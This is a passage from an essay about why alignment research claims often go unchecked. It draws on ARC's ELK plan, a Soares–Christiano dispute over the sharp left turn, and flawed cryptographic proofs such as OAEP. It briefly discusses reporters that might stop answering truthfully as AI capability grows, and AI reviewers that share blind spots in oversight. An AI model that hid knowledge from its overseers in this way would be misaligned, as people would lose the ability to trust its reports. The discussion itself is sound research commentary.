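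He kept postponing publication because he couldn't explain the plan to the satisfaction of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who knew the whole plan best. He compares this to failing a Turing test. He hoped to finish once he understood their thinking better, but he says he never fully did. He published only after leaving, when he expected his understanding to get worse, and he apologised for his part in ARC saying so little in public.

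This affected the quality of the check as well as its timing. Matolcsi warns that his essays probably misrepresent ARC in some serious ways, and that when he says ARC has no solution to a problem, somebody may have had one he didn't understand. If a mathematician was still this unsure after working on the plan for 15 months, an outsider had very little chance of checking it.

Unwritten plans also make it easy to put off a difficulty. Matolcsi reports that when the team got stuck on its hardest questions, people often said they would deal with them after solving the problem of empirical regularities, the facts that an explanation has to accept without explaining. He came to think that this might be the central problem of the plan, and that the team was avoiding it. A written list of the remaining problems would have made it easier to see how many of them depended on this one.

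The most likely reason is that the plan was hard to explain and still changing, and that the people who understood it best had other things to do. It would be wrong to infer that ARC was hiding anything. Matolcsi's account comes from one former employee and covers one small organisation, but it is much more direct evidence than we have for most explanations of why claims go unchecked.

Writing a plan down may also expose its authors to criticism that vaguer colleagues avoid. Matolcsi seems to have worried about this, because he asks readers not to think less of ARC, if its ambitious plan fails, than of researchers who never had such a plan. In his understanding, most people who study the inner workings of models have no specific path in mind from their research to a solution to alignment. His own essays list many ways ARC's plan could fail, and nobody could write such a list for researchers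 who have no plan. If funders and colleagues hold such criticism against the people with plans, they give everyone a reason to stay vague.

### What happened when an outsider tried

Some of the claims we have been discussing did get an outside check. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed other researchers' proposals, including ELK and the work of Armstrong and Wentworth, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

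Soares judged the proposals by whether they dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system's abilities to start generalising very widely at some point, and its alignment to generalise much less well. Many of the properties that had kept the system safe would then break. He thought most current research neglected this problem, though he found some proposals promising.

Soares objected that ELK's reporter, the part of the model meant to answer questions truthfully, might stop working just as the AI's capabilities took off. Christiano replied that this sounded like saying "you might not be able to solve ELK". The only other reading he could suggest was that the AI might build up knowledge by some process other than ordinary training, which the reporter would also have to keep up with. He thought the discussion was "too vague to be helpful". He also accepted that the other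 side could reasonably find ARC's hopes for solving ELK too vague to engage with. He felt much the same about Soares's arguments that alignment is hard.

An explicit conditional would have helped here. If solving ELK means having a reporter that answers truthfully at the AI's current level of ability, then a reporter that fails after a jump in ability is a counterexample to any claim that solving ELK is enough for safety, because ELK is solved and the original problem isn't. If solving ELK means having a reporter that stays truthful however capable the AI becomes, then the same scenario is a prediction that nobody will solve ELK, and it doesn't affect the reduction. Christiano seems to have had something like the more demanding definition in mind. Because the definition was left unstated, two capable people who both wanted to discuss the question couldn't agree on which claim the objection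 was about.

A referee might have made them settle the definition first, but only if both sides accepted the referee's idea of a clear argument. Christiano thought they disagreed about "what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable" in alignment. He described his own work as trying to formalize heuristic arguments, then looking for the best arguments that his plans would fail. Soares's argument is about how a whole class of future systems will behave, and it may be impossible to formalize. Even ARC, refereeing its own contest with published rules, had to make many fuzzy judgment calls.

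Critics also have to deal with claims that change. Amending a claim after a counterexample is fine, and the builder in the ELK game is supposed to do it, but it becomes a problem when each amendment makes the claim vaguer. ARC's recent changes seem to have made its claims less vague. The researcher who replied to Matolcsi described the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and the plan now includes estimates that anyone can compare with sampling. But even a good amendment makes earlier criticism out of date. Matolcsi spent over a year trying to understand a plan that ARC has since partly replaced, and someone considering a similar project might reasonably decide against it.

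### A proof that stood for seven years

Vagueness, unwritten plans and the lack of referees are not the whole explanation. Cryptographers have exact definitions, written proofs and refereed conferences, and they earn recognition for breaking each other's schemes, yet a mistake about one of their best-known schemes survived from 1994 to 2001.

The scheme is OAEP, a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with RSA. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994. The sender adds some zeros to the end of the message, picks a random string r, and computes two strings:

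s = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

G and H are public scrambling functions, and ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The sender then encrypts s and t together. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the result if the zeros are missing, so that an attacker can't easily produce a valid message by tampering.

Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway's proof covered an attacker who sees a target ciphertext and can then get any other ciphertext decrypted. They also believed it worked with any encryption function that is hard to reverse without the key, not only RSA. In 2001, Victor Shoup described a hypothetical function for which this fails. It leaves one part of its input, s, readable and hides only the other part, t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without learning what t is. Such a function could still be hard to reverse, because nobody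 can recover t without the key.

The attacker reads s and flips some of the bits that carry the message, which gives a new string s′. The receiver will now compute H(s′) instead of H(s), so the attacker also flips the bits of t wherever H(s) and H(s′) differ. This keeps r and G(r) the same, so the zeros are intact and the result is a valid encryption of a slightly altered message. It isn't the target ciphertext, so the attacker may ask for its decryption, then flip the same bits back to get the original message.

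Shoup described a counterexample to a reduction. The original problem was to encrypt messages securely, and the core problem was to find a function that is hard to reverse. In the case Shoup described, the core problem has a solution but the original problem does not.

RSA doesn't have the properties that Shoup's attack needs, and Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues proved in the same year that OAEP is secure when used with RSA. However, their reduction runs the attacker twice, so an attacker who succeeds with probability ε gives a way to break RSA with probability of only about ε². If ε is one in a thousand, that is one in a million. In 2011, Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a proof that a computer had checked step by step, and they reported that it fixed some small errors remaining in the earlier published proofs.

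As far as anyone knows, nobody lost any secrets because of the gap, but this was partly luck. The PKCS#1 standard adopted OAEP in 1998 to replace the padding that Bleichenbacher had just broken, so people relied on the scheme for three years before it had a correct proof.

Koblitz and Menezes have collected other cases, one of which Menezes found himself. In 2005, Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a protocol for two people to agree on a secret key. He claimed that he had proved it secure, and that the proof made it safe to leave out a time-consuming check on the other person's public key. In the same year, Menezes showed that the proof was wrong and that the design was also flawed, since without the check an attacker could in some circumstances recover a victim's private key.

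Menezes probably looked so soon because he had the knowledge to check the proof and an obvious reason to do so. HMQV was meant to improve on MQV, an older protocol he had co-designed. When nobody has such a reason, a flaw can last much longer. OCB2, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, had a security proof from 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu didn't show how to forge messages in it until 2018.

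These proofs were precise enough for one person to refute them conclusively. Once Shoup had described his function, nobody disputed what "secure" meant, whereas Christiano and Soares got stuck on a dispute of that kind. But the proofs' precision was not enough to get them checked. OAEP had referees, thousands of potential readers and a place in an important standard, and it still took seven years for somebody to read the argument with enough suspicion. People found the error in the first theorem about prover-estimator debate much faster, and they became co-authors of the corrected paper. Co-authorship is a good reward for checking, but it depended on the original authors' generosity.

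We only know about the flaws somebody found, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of security proofs are wrong. But the cases suggest we should ask who has tried to break a claim and what they stood to gain.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI systems have made some kinds of checking easier, most clearly for claims that already have a formal statement. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2011, writing the proof for OAEP in this form was a research project for specialists. AI systems can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust them, because the proof assistant will reject their mistakes. Arb Research lists a benchmark for the closely related task of writing programs that provably meet a formal specification.

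A proof assistant might not have caught the problem with OAEP, though. Bellare and Rogaway had proved that an attacker couldn't produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside it. Their definition of this property didn't allow for an attacker who has seen other people's ciphertexts, but people wrongly believed that the property was enough to protect against that attacker too. A proof assistant could have confirmed the theorem without correcting this belief. It would have exposed the gap only if somebody had tried to use it to prove the stronger claim.

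The same will be true of alignment. Proof assistants help most with claims such as those about debate or backdoors, and even then a person has to check that the formal statement matches the informal one.

Some claims without a proof are also easy to check if they include a number, as ARC's claims about its estimators now do. AI agents can run many of these repetitive tests.

There is less evidence that AI reviewers can check a typical informal claim. They can list unstated assumptions, ask what would count as a solution and suggest counterexamples, and trying this takes almost no effort. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many real faults, but in empirical papers, which have data and methods to examine.

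Criticism that is easy to produce can also be bad. The commenter pointed out that the imaginary critique of AE Studio had all the marks of text written by a language model. Arb says it used models only for one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. Its automated searches also missed relevant work in systematic ways, so people went through the links by hand. That was in 2025, and newer models are probably more reliable. But if a model produces 20 objections to a claim and 18 are confused, the claim's author has to read all of them to find the two that matter, and may well give up before then.

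AI reviewers may also share blind spots with one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable. If ten AI reviewers all fail to find a counterexample, that is therefore much weaker evidence for the reduction than the same result from ten independent reviewers. AI reviewers have also learned about alignment from the same forum posts as human researchers, so they may miss what the researchers miss.

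AI could do more about the other obstacles. When a plan exists only in two people's heads, AI could interview them, draft an explicit conditional and let them correct it, which is roughly the job Matolcsi found so difficult. It could also redo a check whenever the claim changes, so that an amendment no longer wastes a year of a critic's work. Nobody seems to have shown yet that this works for a real alignment plan. It would be easy to try on ARC's plan as it stood in 2024, because we can compare the objections an AI finds with the ones Matolcsi published, provided the AI hasn't already read his essays.
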